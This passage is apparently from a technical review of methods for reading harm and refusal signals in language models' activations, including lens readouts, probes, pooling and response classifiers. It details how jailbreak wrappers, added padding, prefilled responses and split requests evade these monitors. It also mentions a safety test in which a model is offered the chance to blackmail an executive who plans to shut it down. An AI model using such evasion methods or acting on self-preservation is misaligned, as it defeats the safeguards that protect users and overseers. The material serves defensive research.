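The Jacobian lens shows more directly when a concern arises. Gurnee and colleagues gave a chat model a message from a user who mentions taking a dose of Tylenol and then writes that "all my pain is gone". They read the activation at the word "is", a little more than halfway through the layers. The lens's top words included "safely" and "safe" when the dose was 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose.

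Only the number differs between the two messages, so a list of dangerous words could not tell them apart. The concern also appears well before the user's request and the template tokens. In the base model, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, although the base model went on to give a similar answer. Chat training therefore seems to make the assistant's reaction begin earlier, while the model is still reading the prompt. Similarly, when messages mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy ranked higher during the user's turn in the chat model than in the base model.

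This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a judgement of harm can be readable before the template begins. But the user in the Tylenol example describes a hazard without bad intent, and the model responds with concern instead of a refusal, so the lens might not show the subject of a malicious request just before the model refuses it.

What a reading shows also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues found persistent, abstract content between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, the lens predicts the next token, so before a refusal it will probably show "I" or "sorry". Someone who reads only those layers may conclude that nothing else is there, even though the middle layers at the same token could contain other content.

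In a safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that reveal a chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. At the final position before the model's turn, the lens readout included "leverage" and "threatening". So activations at the end of a prompt can represent ideas about the situation as well as the next word. The model was not refusing a user's request, though, and no user had asked it for blackmail.

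### Reading the lens at the last prompt token

Some newer work applies the lens directly to harmful prompts. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) takes all its readings at the last prompt token. It also describes an earlier method, JADR, which counts the top-ranked words in each layer at that token that appear on lists of safety-related words, giving higher ranks more weight. JADR then compares harmful prompts with safe ones in Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models.

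In one JADR result, an "abliterated" model (one with its refusal direction removed) stayed fluent, but its readouts no longer showed recognition of danger. This could mean that removing the refusal direction also damages the model's judgement of harm. It is hard to reconcile with the fine-tuned models of Zhao and colleagues, which had learned to answer harmful requests but kept almost the same harm reading, though that reading was taken at the last instruction token.

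Another explanation is that the lens also picks up words the model is likely to write later. A model about to write "I can't help with that because it is illegal" may show "illegal" in the readout because the word belongs to the coming refusal. Removing the refusal would then remove the word, even if the model still represented the request as dangerous. The two explanations make different predictions about harmful prompts that an ordinary chat model answers. If danger words still appear on those prompts, they can't come from a planned refusal, but if they disappear, the lens adds little to a refusal probe.

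Each model's lens comes from its own weights, so a difference between two models' readouts could come from the activations or from the lens. *DANGERLENS* (2026) fits a separate lens to each version of a model on 1,000 generic texts, then checks whether the comparison changes when two versions share one lens. A comparison between an abliterated model and its original needs the same check.

*J-Anchor* (2026) uses the lens for defence, with one set of directions for refusal and another for harmfulness, both built from the lens's vocabulary. When someone prefills the start of a response to stop the model from refusing, the method uses the activation at the header of the assistant's turn as a reference for restoring the refusal. This makes sense only if the template tokens carry a refusal signal specific to the request, which is a weaker requirement than representing what the request is about.

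### Features during the refusal itself

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) reads a model's internal features while the model writes a refusal, to find out whether they match the refusal or whether features for hazardous content stay active. The study used 75 biology prompts, of which 23 were harmless, 30 could serve good or bad ends, and 22 came close to real hazards.

His most striking result concerns the chat template rather than features. Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, refused 65 of the 75 prompts with the template and none without it. That is a much larger effect than Zhao and colleagues found when they deleted the template tokens after the user's text. But even with the template, the model distinguished harmful from harmless prompts poorly. It refused all but ten prompts, so it must have refused at least 13 of the 23 harmless ones.

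The count also depends heavily on the setup. When DeLeeuw limited replies to 80 tokens, he recorded no refusals. The limit can't change the activation at the last prompt token or the first 80 tokens of a reply, so the refusals must have come later in the text, or the labelling procedure failed to recognise them when they were cut short.

To compare the reply with the model's internal state, DeLeeuw defined a divergence score:

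D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

Here s describes the reply as a mixture of five labels (refuse, comply, partial, hedge and evade). The vector f contains the average strength of five groups of features (biology, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and deception) while the model writes. The matrix T converts s into the expected pattern of features. D is 0 when the expected and observed patterns point the same way, and it grows as they diverge.

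Suppose there were only two feature groups, refusal and hazard, and a sound refusal should give the pattern (1, 0). If the observed pattern is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.8 and D is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If hazard features dominate and the pattern is (0.6, 0.8), D rises to 0.4. DeLeeuw would call a refusal with a high D shallow, because hazard features stay active while the model declines.

In a run on Gemma 4 with replies of up to 150 tokens, the score D averaged 0.249 for 16 refusals and 0.896 for 59 answers, with no overlap. The formula for D includes the label, so D would take one value for refusals and another for answers even if f were the same for all 75 prompts. The scores within each group were almost identical, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.001, which suggests that f was nearly the same for all of them. The gap is therefore very weak evidence that the features distinguish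 refusals from answers.

DeLeeuw's test of Gemma 2 2B bears more directly on content. He gave the model 100 more explicit prompts close to real hazards, and it refused 67. The hazard features stayed active in 39 of those refusals. If these features represent hazards, the model still represented the hazardous content in more than half of its refusals. But he averaged their activations over the words of the reply, so a refusal that names a pathogen would activate them by itself. It is also doubtful that the refusal features represent refusal, since they were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts that should have produced no refusal signal. DeLeeuw suggests that they may detect biology instead of hazard.

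DeLeeuw acknowledges these limits. He built the project alone in a weekend and selected features statistically without confirming what they meant. Many of the top features concerned general technical or governance vocabulary. When he fitted T on prompts with a different framing, the order of the harmless and hazardous groups reversed. His score is an interesting proposal for an audit, but it is not yet a reliable measure of what remains in the activations when a model refuses.

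### Averaging features over a turn

A sparse feature may be active on the word "overdosing" and nearly inactive two tokens later, so a monitor that reads only one position can easily miss it. Training an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn addresses this weakness, and should favour features for what the message is about over features for individual words.

Averaging a feature's strength over the user's turn understates short mentions. If a drug feature has a strength of 8 on two tokens of a 40-token message and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.4. A feature for polite requests with a strength of 1 on every token has an average of 1 and appears more important. A long cover story around a brief harmful request could lower the average for the harmful content in the same way. The average still gives a reading before the model answers, but it can't show whether the last prompt token holds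 the topic, because most of the signal may come from the user's words.

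## Why probes at the last prompt token miss some harmful requests

Many proposed monitors use a probe that reads only the last prompt token, although averaging over a turn avoids relying on a single token. These probes do well on plainly worded requests but miss harmful requests more often when the requests are embedded in a role-play or a list of innocent tasks. The activation may no longer contain a usable sign of harm, or the probe may have learned to detect the wrong sign.

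### SafeSwitch

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a system called SafeSwitch that acts on what its probes read. One probe estimates how likely the request is to be harmful, and the other how likely the model is to comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two estimates:

p(harmful response) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

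If the product is above 0.5, SafeSwitch turns on a "refusal head", extra weights at the model's output that make the words of a refusal more likely. Otherwise the model responds as usual.

The compliance probe can't make up for a harmful request that the harm probe misses, because SafeSwitch multiplies their scores. Suppose the harm probe gives 0.9. If the compliance probe gives 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the refusal head switches on. If the compliance probe gives 0.2, the product is 0.18 and SafeSwitch leaves the model to refuse by itself. But if the harm probe gives only 0.4, the product can't exceed 0.4, so the refusal head stays off even if the model is certain to comply.

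Han and colleagues trained the probes on requests from Sorry-Bench. To make the probes less likely to rely on sentence structure, they had GPT-4 write a harmless version of each request. For example, a question about household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became one about desserts to serve at a friend's party.

When both probes read the last prompt token in the last few layers, they predicted harmful replies with an F1 score above 85%. (F1 falls if a detector misses harmful replies or raises false alarms.) Letting the model write three tokens first raised the score above 90%, so Han and colleagues used that version in their main tests. The extra tokens helped only the compliance probe, and the harm probe did much worse on them than on the prompt alone.

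In the main tests, SafeSwitch cut Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with Sorry-Bench requests from 58% to 7%. Leaving the refusal head on for every prompt cut compliance to 2%, but it also lowered the model's score on harmless requests that sound harmful from 73.5 to 36.5. SafeSwitch lowered that score only to 62.5, so the probes are useful for deciding when to refuse.

The probes made the most mistakes on the kinds of request that the model complied with most often. In one case, they missed a request for an insulting remark about someone's parenting because it came third in a list, after questions about quantum computers and programming.

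### The same requests in a wrapper

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested whether a harm probe of this kind still detects a request once someone has wrapped it. The study used the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama 3.1 8B and trained similar ones for Mistral 7B and OLMo-3 7B, all on plain harmful and harmless prompts. It took Sorry-Bench requests that the probes had not seen and placed them in jailbreak templates from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models. This made 900 wrapped prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe flagged at the last prompt token:

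| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Sorry-Bench requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes flagged at least 96% of plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests alone don't explain the drop. Lowering the threshold would not be a good fix, because the probes already flag 23% to 36% of the harmless questions.

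Widening the probes does not reliably reduce the misses. Each probe first compresses the activation from about 4,000 numbers to 64, which could be too few. Doda trained wider versions that keep up to 1,024. Detection of wrapped prompts rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo-3. In Mistral it moved between 83% and 92% with no steady trend, which suggests that some of the variation comes from the training runs.

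### Probe-visible energy

Doda then asked whether the missed prompts differ from harmless ones in ways that the probe can't register. The first step of the probe computes 64 weighted sums of the activation. If a change in the activation leaves all 64 sums the same, it can't affect the probe's output. For any direction d in activation space, the "probe-visible energy" is the share of its squared length that the probe can register:

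E(d) = |Pd|² / |d|²

Pd is the part of d that lies in the space spanned by the probe's 64 weight vectors. Suppose an activation had three entries and the probe used only the first two. If d = (2, 1, 2), its squared length is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Pd is then (2, 1, 0), with a squared length of 5, so the energy is 5/9, or about 56%.

The study computed this energy for two differences between average activations:

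| Difference | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful minus harmless prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Missed wrapped minus harmless prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

A random direction would have about 1.6% of its energy in the 64 dimensions that the probe uses, out of about 4,000. The difference between missed and harmless prompts has only about twice that share. Doda concludes that wrappers move the activation away from the contrast that the probe learned from plain requests. The probe catches the wrapped prompts that still resemble plain harmful ones.

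This conclusion is plausible, but the energy figures add little support for it. The missed prompts are those the probe scored as harmless, so their activations must look fairly harmless in the dimensions the probe uses. The other 96% to 98% of the difference could include a leftover sign of harm, but it could also reflect the length and style of the wrapper. Harmless requests in the same wrappers would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study included none.

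### High scores before the last token

The study also ran the same probe at every token of the wrapped prompts it had missed. The original request could be found word for word in 87 of the 250 missed prompts in Llama, 65 of 118 in Mistral and 127 of 328 in OLMo-3. In all of these, the probe flagged at least one token of the request but scored the last prompt token as harmless. In Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

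Doda takes this to mean that the probe can detect evidence of harm at the request but can no longer detect it at the end of the prompt. As a check, the study scored 100 plain harmful requests per model, and their scores mostly stayed high to the end. So the wrapper seems to cause the low final score.

If the probe flags the request, a wrapped prompt can be caught by flagging any prompt in which any token scores high. In all three models, this rule flagged every wrapped prompt, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest question.

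That failure also weakens the finding about position. In Llama, the highest score within a harmless XSTest question averaged 0.998, the same as within the harmful requests, while the score at the harmless question's last token averaged 0.229. The missed attacks show nearly the same pattern of a very high score somewhere in the prompt and a low one at the end, so the high score on the request may have little to do with harm. The probe was trained only on activations at the last prompt token, which gives little reason to trust its scores at other positions. There is again no comparison with a harmless request in the same wrapper.

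### Scoring the whole sequence

Doda's other approach uses the activations across all of the user's text. It reduces each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training activations vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which tends to produce a certain kind of vector. A new prompt gets the score

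s = [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)] / T

where T is the number of tokens. If a 50-token prompt has a log-probability of −3,000 under the harmful model and −3,025 under the harmless one, s is 25/50 = 0.5. The division by T stops long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. The study set the threshold on the plain training prompts, without using any wrapped ones.

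| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped prompts flagged | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Last-token misses recovered | 236 of 250 | 106 of 118 | 310 of 328 |
| Harmless XSTest questions flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

This method catches more attacks than the last-token probe and raises fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the extra catches. But Doda presents it as a diagnostic rather than a detector ready for use. False alarms remain, the hidden states needn't correspond to anything in the model, and the study did not test attackers who adapt to the method or attacks of controlled length.

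Prompt length could affect the scores. Among prompts of the same kind, longer ones tended to score somewhat higher in most cases, with correlations between length and score ranging from −0.03 to 0.48. We can't tell from these correlations whether length or style helps to separate the wrapped prompts from XSTest, which consists of short, plain questions.

The method also reads more tokens than the probe and uses different dimensions of each activation. Its 64 dimensions capture between 11.5% and 33.7% of the difference between missed and harmless prompts, far more than the probe's. So the improvement may come from the dimensions rather than the earlier tokens. Fitting a classifier to the same 64 dimensions at the last prompt token alone would show how much the dimensions contribute.

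In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested Latent Guard on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests with the same kind of jailbreak wrapping. Latent Guard is Zhao and colleagues' detector, which reads the last instruction token. Mishra and colleagues added the share of harmful prompts it missed to the share of harmless prompts it flagged. Random guessing would give a total of 1, and Latent Guard's total was between 0.78 and 0.96 in all 15 models. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' own tests, it had caught every harmful role-play prompt in two of three models. A detector can therefore catch every wrapped harmful prompt and still do little better than chance when some wrapped prompts are harmless.

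### Sentinel

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues are much more optimistic about detecting harmful requests at the last prompt token. Their detector, Sentinel, combines activations at that token from five to eight layers. They argue that wrapped requests succeed because later layers override a safety signal that the middle layers still contain. They report that wrappers such as role-play reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%.

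Suppose both figures are percentage points on the same prompts, and the probe at first flagged at least as many prompts as the model refused. Then, after the wrapping, at least 35 of every 100 prompts must have been flagged by the probe but not refused by the model. A probe at the same position that seemed unreliable in Doda's tests would be detecting many of the requests that matter most, those the model fails to refuse.

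The training data give reason to doubt this. The harmful examples were 1,000 sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe prompts derived from web images, and the harmless examples were 1,000 sentences about the beauty of home life. A probe could separate these sets just by recognising sexual language or domestic scenes. Sentinel's best results are on I2P, SneakyPrompt and MMA, which are also collections of prompts for image generators.

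Sentinel did much worse on Labelled, a mix of tweets, requests and synthetic text. The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 84% of these texts are harmful, so flagging everything would be about 84% accurate. Sentinel was also about 84% accurate in all six models with published results, and it flagged roughly 90% or more of the harmless texts. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful ones. A detector that flags so many harmless texts could easily keep flagging wrapped prompts without detecting the harm in them.

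Liu and colleagues also do not report how Sentinel did on prompts that the model answered. They compare Sentinel with the model's own judgement by asking the model to rate a user's input from 0 to 100 for safety. A model may give an input a low rating and still answer it, so beating these ratings does not show that Sentinel catches requests that the model fails to refuse.

In tests, an attacker who could see a single-layer probe's weights defeated it in every case, after an average of 13 rounds of changes to the added text. Attacks on the multi-layer version succeeded at most 58% of the time. Reading several layers probably makes deliberate evasion harder, although a 58% success rate for attackers is still high for a safety system.

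### Refused prompts in the test set

Doda, like Liu and colleagues, counts a flagged harmful prompt as a success whether or not the model would have answered it. This can make a monitor look much better than it is. If the model is about to refuse, a probe at the last prompt token can flag the prompt from the refusal signal alone, which adds no protection because the refusal would have stopped the request anyway. Harm and refusal mostly coincide in test sets for the same reason they do in training sets.

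Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful prompts, and the model refuses 80 and answers 20. One monitor detects only refusal, and the other detects harm imperfectly. Both raise the same number of false alarms on harmless prompts.

| | Refusal monitor | Harm monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 80 refused prompts | 78 | 56 |
| Flagged among the 20 answered prompts | 0 | 14 |
| Recall on all harmful prompts | 78% | 70% |
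| Recall on answered prompts | 0% | 70% |

An operator who compared the overall recall would choose the refusal monitor, which catches none of the requests that get through.

AUROC can hide the failure too. Suppose a refusal monitor scores every refused harmful prompt above every harmless one, but can't tell answered harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the model refuses a share q of the harmful prompts, then

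AUROC = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = (1 + q) / 2

A monitor may perfectly separate the harmful requests a model refuses from harmless requests, but do no better than chance on the harmful requests the model answers. If the model refuses 80% of harmful requests, this monitor's AUROC is 0.90. Llama 3 8B refused 96% of AdvBench requests in tests by Zhao and colleagues, so the monitor's AUROC there would be 0.98.

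Han and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their own evaluation because their two probes together have to predict a harmful reply, so flagging a request that the model refuses counts as an error. The harm probe also appears to detect more than refusal. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 58% of their Sorry-Bench test requests, while the released probe flagged 95% of the plain Sorry-Bench requests in Doda's test. If the two test sets are comparable, at least 53% of requests were both flagged and answered, so the probe flagged over nine in ten of the requests that the model answered.

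That is much better than a refusal monitor could do, but Sorry-Bench contains many rewordings of the same requests, so the probe may have been trained on close variants of the test prompts. The probe also flagged 23% of the harmless XSTest questions, a rate that few operators would accept.

### Scoring answered requests separately

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured recall separately on refused and answered requests. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim, then sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma 4 31B. A request counted as answered if a judge model found that at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 12 of the requests in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form.

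Karne had two graders judge Gemma's answers against the original request. This checks whether the indirect versions were simply milder, in which case Gemma was right to answer them. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and for 297 of these, both graders found at least one harmful answer.

The study set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from real chatbot users. These are the results for the monitors that read Gemma's activations, on the indirect versions:

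| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

An AUROC of 0.91 looks respectable, but the linear probe missed almost four in five of the requests that Gemma answered.

The study doesn't show that these monitors detect only refusal. The linear probe and Latent Guard read the end of the user's text, where the refusal signal tends to be weaker, and the attention probe weighs tokens from the whole input. Stronger evidence comes from text classifiers that don't use Gemma's activations, which also caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered.

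Karne attributes the gap to explicit wording, which both the model and the monitors treat as a sign of harm. When a request is less explicit, the model's harm reading falls, so the model is more likely to answer and the monitor is less likely to flag the request. Among the indirect versions, the requests the model refused had an average harm reading 3.1 standard deviations above the harmless messages. The ones it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 above, which is below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1. So a probe can miss a request for the same reason the model answers it, even if the probe doesn't read refusal.

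Training data seem to be part of the cause. Karne fine-tuned one of the text classifiers on all three wordings of harmful requests, and its recall on answered requests rose from 24% to 98%, but false alarms also increased. After further training to reduce them, recall was 89%. Karne did not test whether the same training would help a probe at the last prompt token.

### Separating shared wording from a model's own decision

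Mishra and colleagues found a way to tell whether a monitor follows the wording of a prompt or the decision of the particular model it reads. They compared pairs of models on harmful and harmless prompts that one model refused and the other answered. For each model, they calculated the AUROC with which its monitor score predicted its own refusals on these prompts, and combined the two values:

Π = AUROC of A + AUROC of B − 1

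Suppose both monitors gave the same scores, based only on each prompt's wording. If these scores predicted A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, they would predict B's with 0.3, because B answered exactly the prompts that A refused. Π would then be 0. If the two AUROCs were 0.7 and 0.6, Π would be 0.3, and at least part of each score would follow its own model's behaviour.

The median Π was 0.04 for Latent Guard's calculation at the last instruction token and 0.23 for the same calculation at the last prompt token. It was 0.45 for the probability that a model's first word opens a refusal. These results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' claim that the last prompt token is more closely tied to the model's own decision, and they cover many more models.

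The same study compared the monitor with the model's refusals on 2,248 reworded prompts. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At the last prompt token, Latent Guard's calculation caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. If r is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the monitor flags a share b of the refused prompts and a of the answered ones, then

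gain over refusal = (1 − r) × a − r × (1 − b)

Across the 15 models, the median of b was 94% and the median of a was 18%. With r = 32%, the gain from answered prompts is 0.68 × 0.18 ≈ 12 points, and the loss from missed refusals is 0.32 × 0.06 ≈ 2 points. (The median of the models' actual gains was 7 points, because medians don't combine exactly.)

Even the 18% may overstate what the monitor adds. Mishra and colleagues labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and as an answer otherwise. An external audit checked 135 harmful prompts whose replies had been labelled as answers, and found harmful help in only 13 of the replies. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in words that weren't on the list. The monitor may therefore have detected many refusals that had been mislabelled as answers.

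Probes trained on more examples caught fewer harmful prompts. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe at the last prompt token caught 8 points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused. With 2,000, it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its scores followed the model's own decisions less closely. One would expect this if much of the useful signal at that token came from refusal, because training on harm labels would then draw the probe away from that signal.

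One important exception came when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless prompts that sound alarming. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught a share of harmful prompts 47 to 57 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. Their predictions mostly did not track the model's refusals, so they seem to have learned something about harm. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the last prompt token also flagged 75% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the model refused only 4%.

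## How the last prompt token compares with other places to read

A monitor can also combine readings from the whole prompt, read the response while the model writes it, or insert the template tokens again partway through the response and read those. Because attention is causal, the reading position limits what the monitor can detect:

| Reading position | What the activation can depend on | When the monitor can report | Added computation |
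|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The whole prompt | Before the response | One score |
| All prompt tokens, pooled | The whole prompt | Before the response | One score per prompt token |
| Response tokens | The prompt and the response so far | During the response | One score per response token |
| Reinserted template tokens | The prompt and the response so far | At each check | A few extra tokens through the model per check |

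The first two rows differ only in how the monitor gathers information from the same text. In the last two, the monitor has more text to evaluate, but the model has already begun to answer.

### Pooling the prompt

Pooling combines many tokens into one score. Mean pooling averages over the tokens, max pooling keeps the highest score, and attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token.

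*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* compares the last token with the mean and with the first token. At every layer, its detector measures the cosine similarity between the activation and a harm direction. A small classifier then labels the prompt from the way the similarity changes across layers. These are the average F1 scores, with a random direction as a control:

| Reading | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
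|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Mean of all tokens | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| First token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Last token, random direction | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Reading the last token scores 2 to 3 points higher than mean pooling in all three models. But the detector learned its harm directions from last-token activations and used the same directions for both methods. A direction learned at one position may work poorly at others, so mean pooling might do better with directions learned from mean-pooled activations.

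The scores in the bottom two rows are surprisingly high. The first token's activation can't depend on anything after it, and in most chat formats the first token is the same marker in every prompt. If the study instead used the first word of the user's text, a score of 80.6 would mean that the opening word alone is enough to predict many of the labels. Either way, the test prompts seem easy to separate for reasons that have little to do with harm, so a two-point lead on them is modest evidence.

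The same study tested whether an attacker could weaken the last-token reading by adding harmless text after a wrapped request. On Llama, the F1 score fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 added tokens and to 81.5 with 200. The full drop of 4.8 points is about half of the detector's original lead over a random direction. A variant that used only the highest reading across the layers started slightly lower, at 85.9, but fell only to 83.8. The study did not test padding against mean pooling, but padding would presumably weaken that too, as a long cover story would.

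*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the last token with max pooling on two other concepts, the truth of answers to questions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The last token separated the labels better for both concepts in all three models, which had 8 to 12 billion parameters. Again, the directions came from last-token activations. Max pooling is especially sensitive to that choice, because one meaningless high score anywhere in the text decides the result. Doda's rule of flagging a prompt if any token scored high had the same weakness.

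Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by training a separate probe for each kind of pooling. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, and the best choice depended on the behaviour:

- **High-stakes conversations**, in which the model's actions could have serious consequences. On real conversations unlike the training data, the best mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.774 and the attention-pooled probe 0.755. The last-token probes reached only 0.687 and 0.686.
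- **Sycophancy**, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim. A last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on a new subject, and the mean-pooled probes did worst.

Bajwa and Poesio attribute the difference to where the evidence lies. The stakes of a conversation depend on details spread through the text, but their sycophantic and candid replies share a fixed opening and usually differ only in the last content word, so averaging dilutes the evidence from that word. In one example, the attention-pooled probe put 38% of its weight on that word.

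They also left the template tokens out of the pooling for high-stakes conversations. These tokens made up 53% of a typical training example and are the same for both labels, so including them had diluted the signal. Their last token is therefore the last word or punctuation mark of the text, not the last prompt token. Sadeghi and Becker used no chat template, so neither comparison tests the position from which a chat model generates the first word of its response.

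### Why a position that mainly carries refusal can still score best

These results can be reconciled with the evidence that the last prompt token mostly reflects the coming refusal, because the studies measure different things. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* labels prompts as harmful or harmless, and a method that detects the coming refusal can predict those labels well. Mean pooling includes many tokens at which the model has not yet prepared a refusal, so it could score lower on this test even if those tokens represented the request better.

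The detector's scores on individual datasets fit this explanation. On Llama, it scored 97.6 on HarmBench, which contains openly harmful requests, but 69.5 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 64.9 on ToxicChat. The study attributes the low scores to harms that are implicit or depend on context. A model is also less likely to refuse such text, so the low scores could reflect either a weak harm signal or a missing refusal signal. Separate scores for refused and answered prompts would help tell the two apart, as they did in Karne's study.

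Truthfulness and sentiment are different again, because the model has no reason to refuse text such as a restaurant review. The last token probably works well for reviews because the overall tone is clearest once the model has read the whole text. This is evidence that activations at the end of a text can summarise it, but it doesn't show that the end of a chat prompt still holds a summary when the model is about to refuse.

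### Prefilled responses and later changes

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and a developer's program adds "Sure, here are the steps" after the template. The activation at the final template token comes before those words, so they can't affect it, and no probe at that position can detect whether they were added. The same is true of a probe that pools activations over the prompt.

This matters more for a refusal reading than for a harm reading. The request hasn't changed, so the harm reading can still flag it, but the refusal reading will still predict a refusal that the prefilled words may prevent. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on AdvBench. When 25 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, refusal rates in several models fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model with stronger protection, refused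 less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

A monitor could instead read at the last prefilled token, where the activation can depend on both the request and the added words. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) argues that this may not be enough for defences that compare a single layer's activation with a reference for harmless text and intervene only if the two differ enough. For example, a defence might push the model towards refusal whenever the cosine similarity to the average harmless activation is below 0.3. If an attacker finds words that give a harmful exchange a similarity of 0.5, the defence does nothing. Repeating the check at every token doesn't help if the similarity stays above 0.3 throughout.

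The argument is sound, but it depends on prefilled responses producing such activations, which it doesn't show. Mitra ran experiments to show this but has since reported errors in the evaluation code that leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. The simpler point about the order of tokens doesn't depend on those experiments.

Howard and colleagues found that even without prefilling, the same prompt can produce either a refusal or an answer because of random sampling. Only a monitor that reads the response can react to whichever occurs.

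### Scoring the response as it appears

Anthropic has tested response probes on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found that attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a program, and ask the model to put them together. Classifiers that read only the prompt can miss such a request, but it often becomes detectable once the model starts to reassemble it in the response.

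Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe scores every token of the exchange from the activations at all layers. Each token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token of a harmless 500-token response had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering the probe, almost 5% of such responses would set it off. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the scores over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 15 and the other 15 tokens score −2, the average is (15 − 30) / 16 ≈ −0.9, which is below a threshold of 0. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1 and the probe flags the exchange. In use, they replace the fixed window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

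Training such a probe raises another problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If two exchanges share an opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to give the opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each position t by

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(k)/τ)

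where z(t) is the averaged score at position t, τ is a constant that they set to 1, and the sum runs over all positions k. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, the weights would be about 0.7% and 99.3%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the highest false score gets nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages it.

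A probe that used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The full probe almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. It also needs far less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a 4-billion-parameter classifier.

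The final system runs the probe first. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of their earlier system, which ran a large classifier on every exchange, although newer models and better engineering account for part of the reduction.

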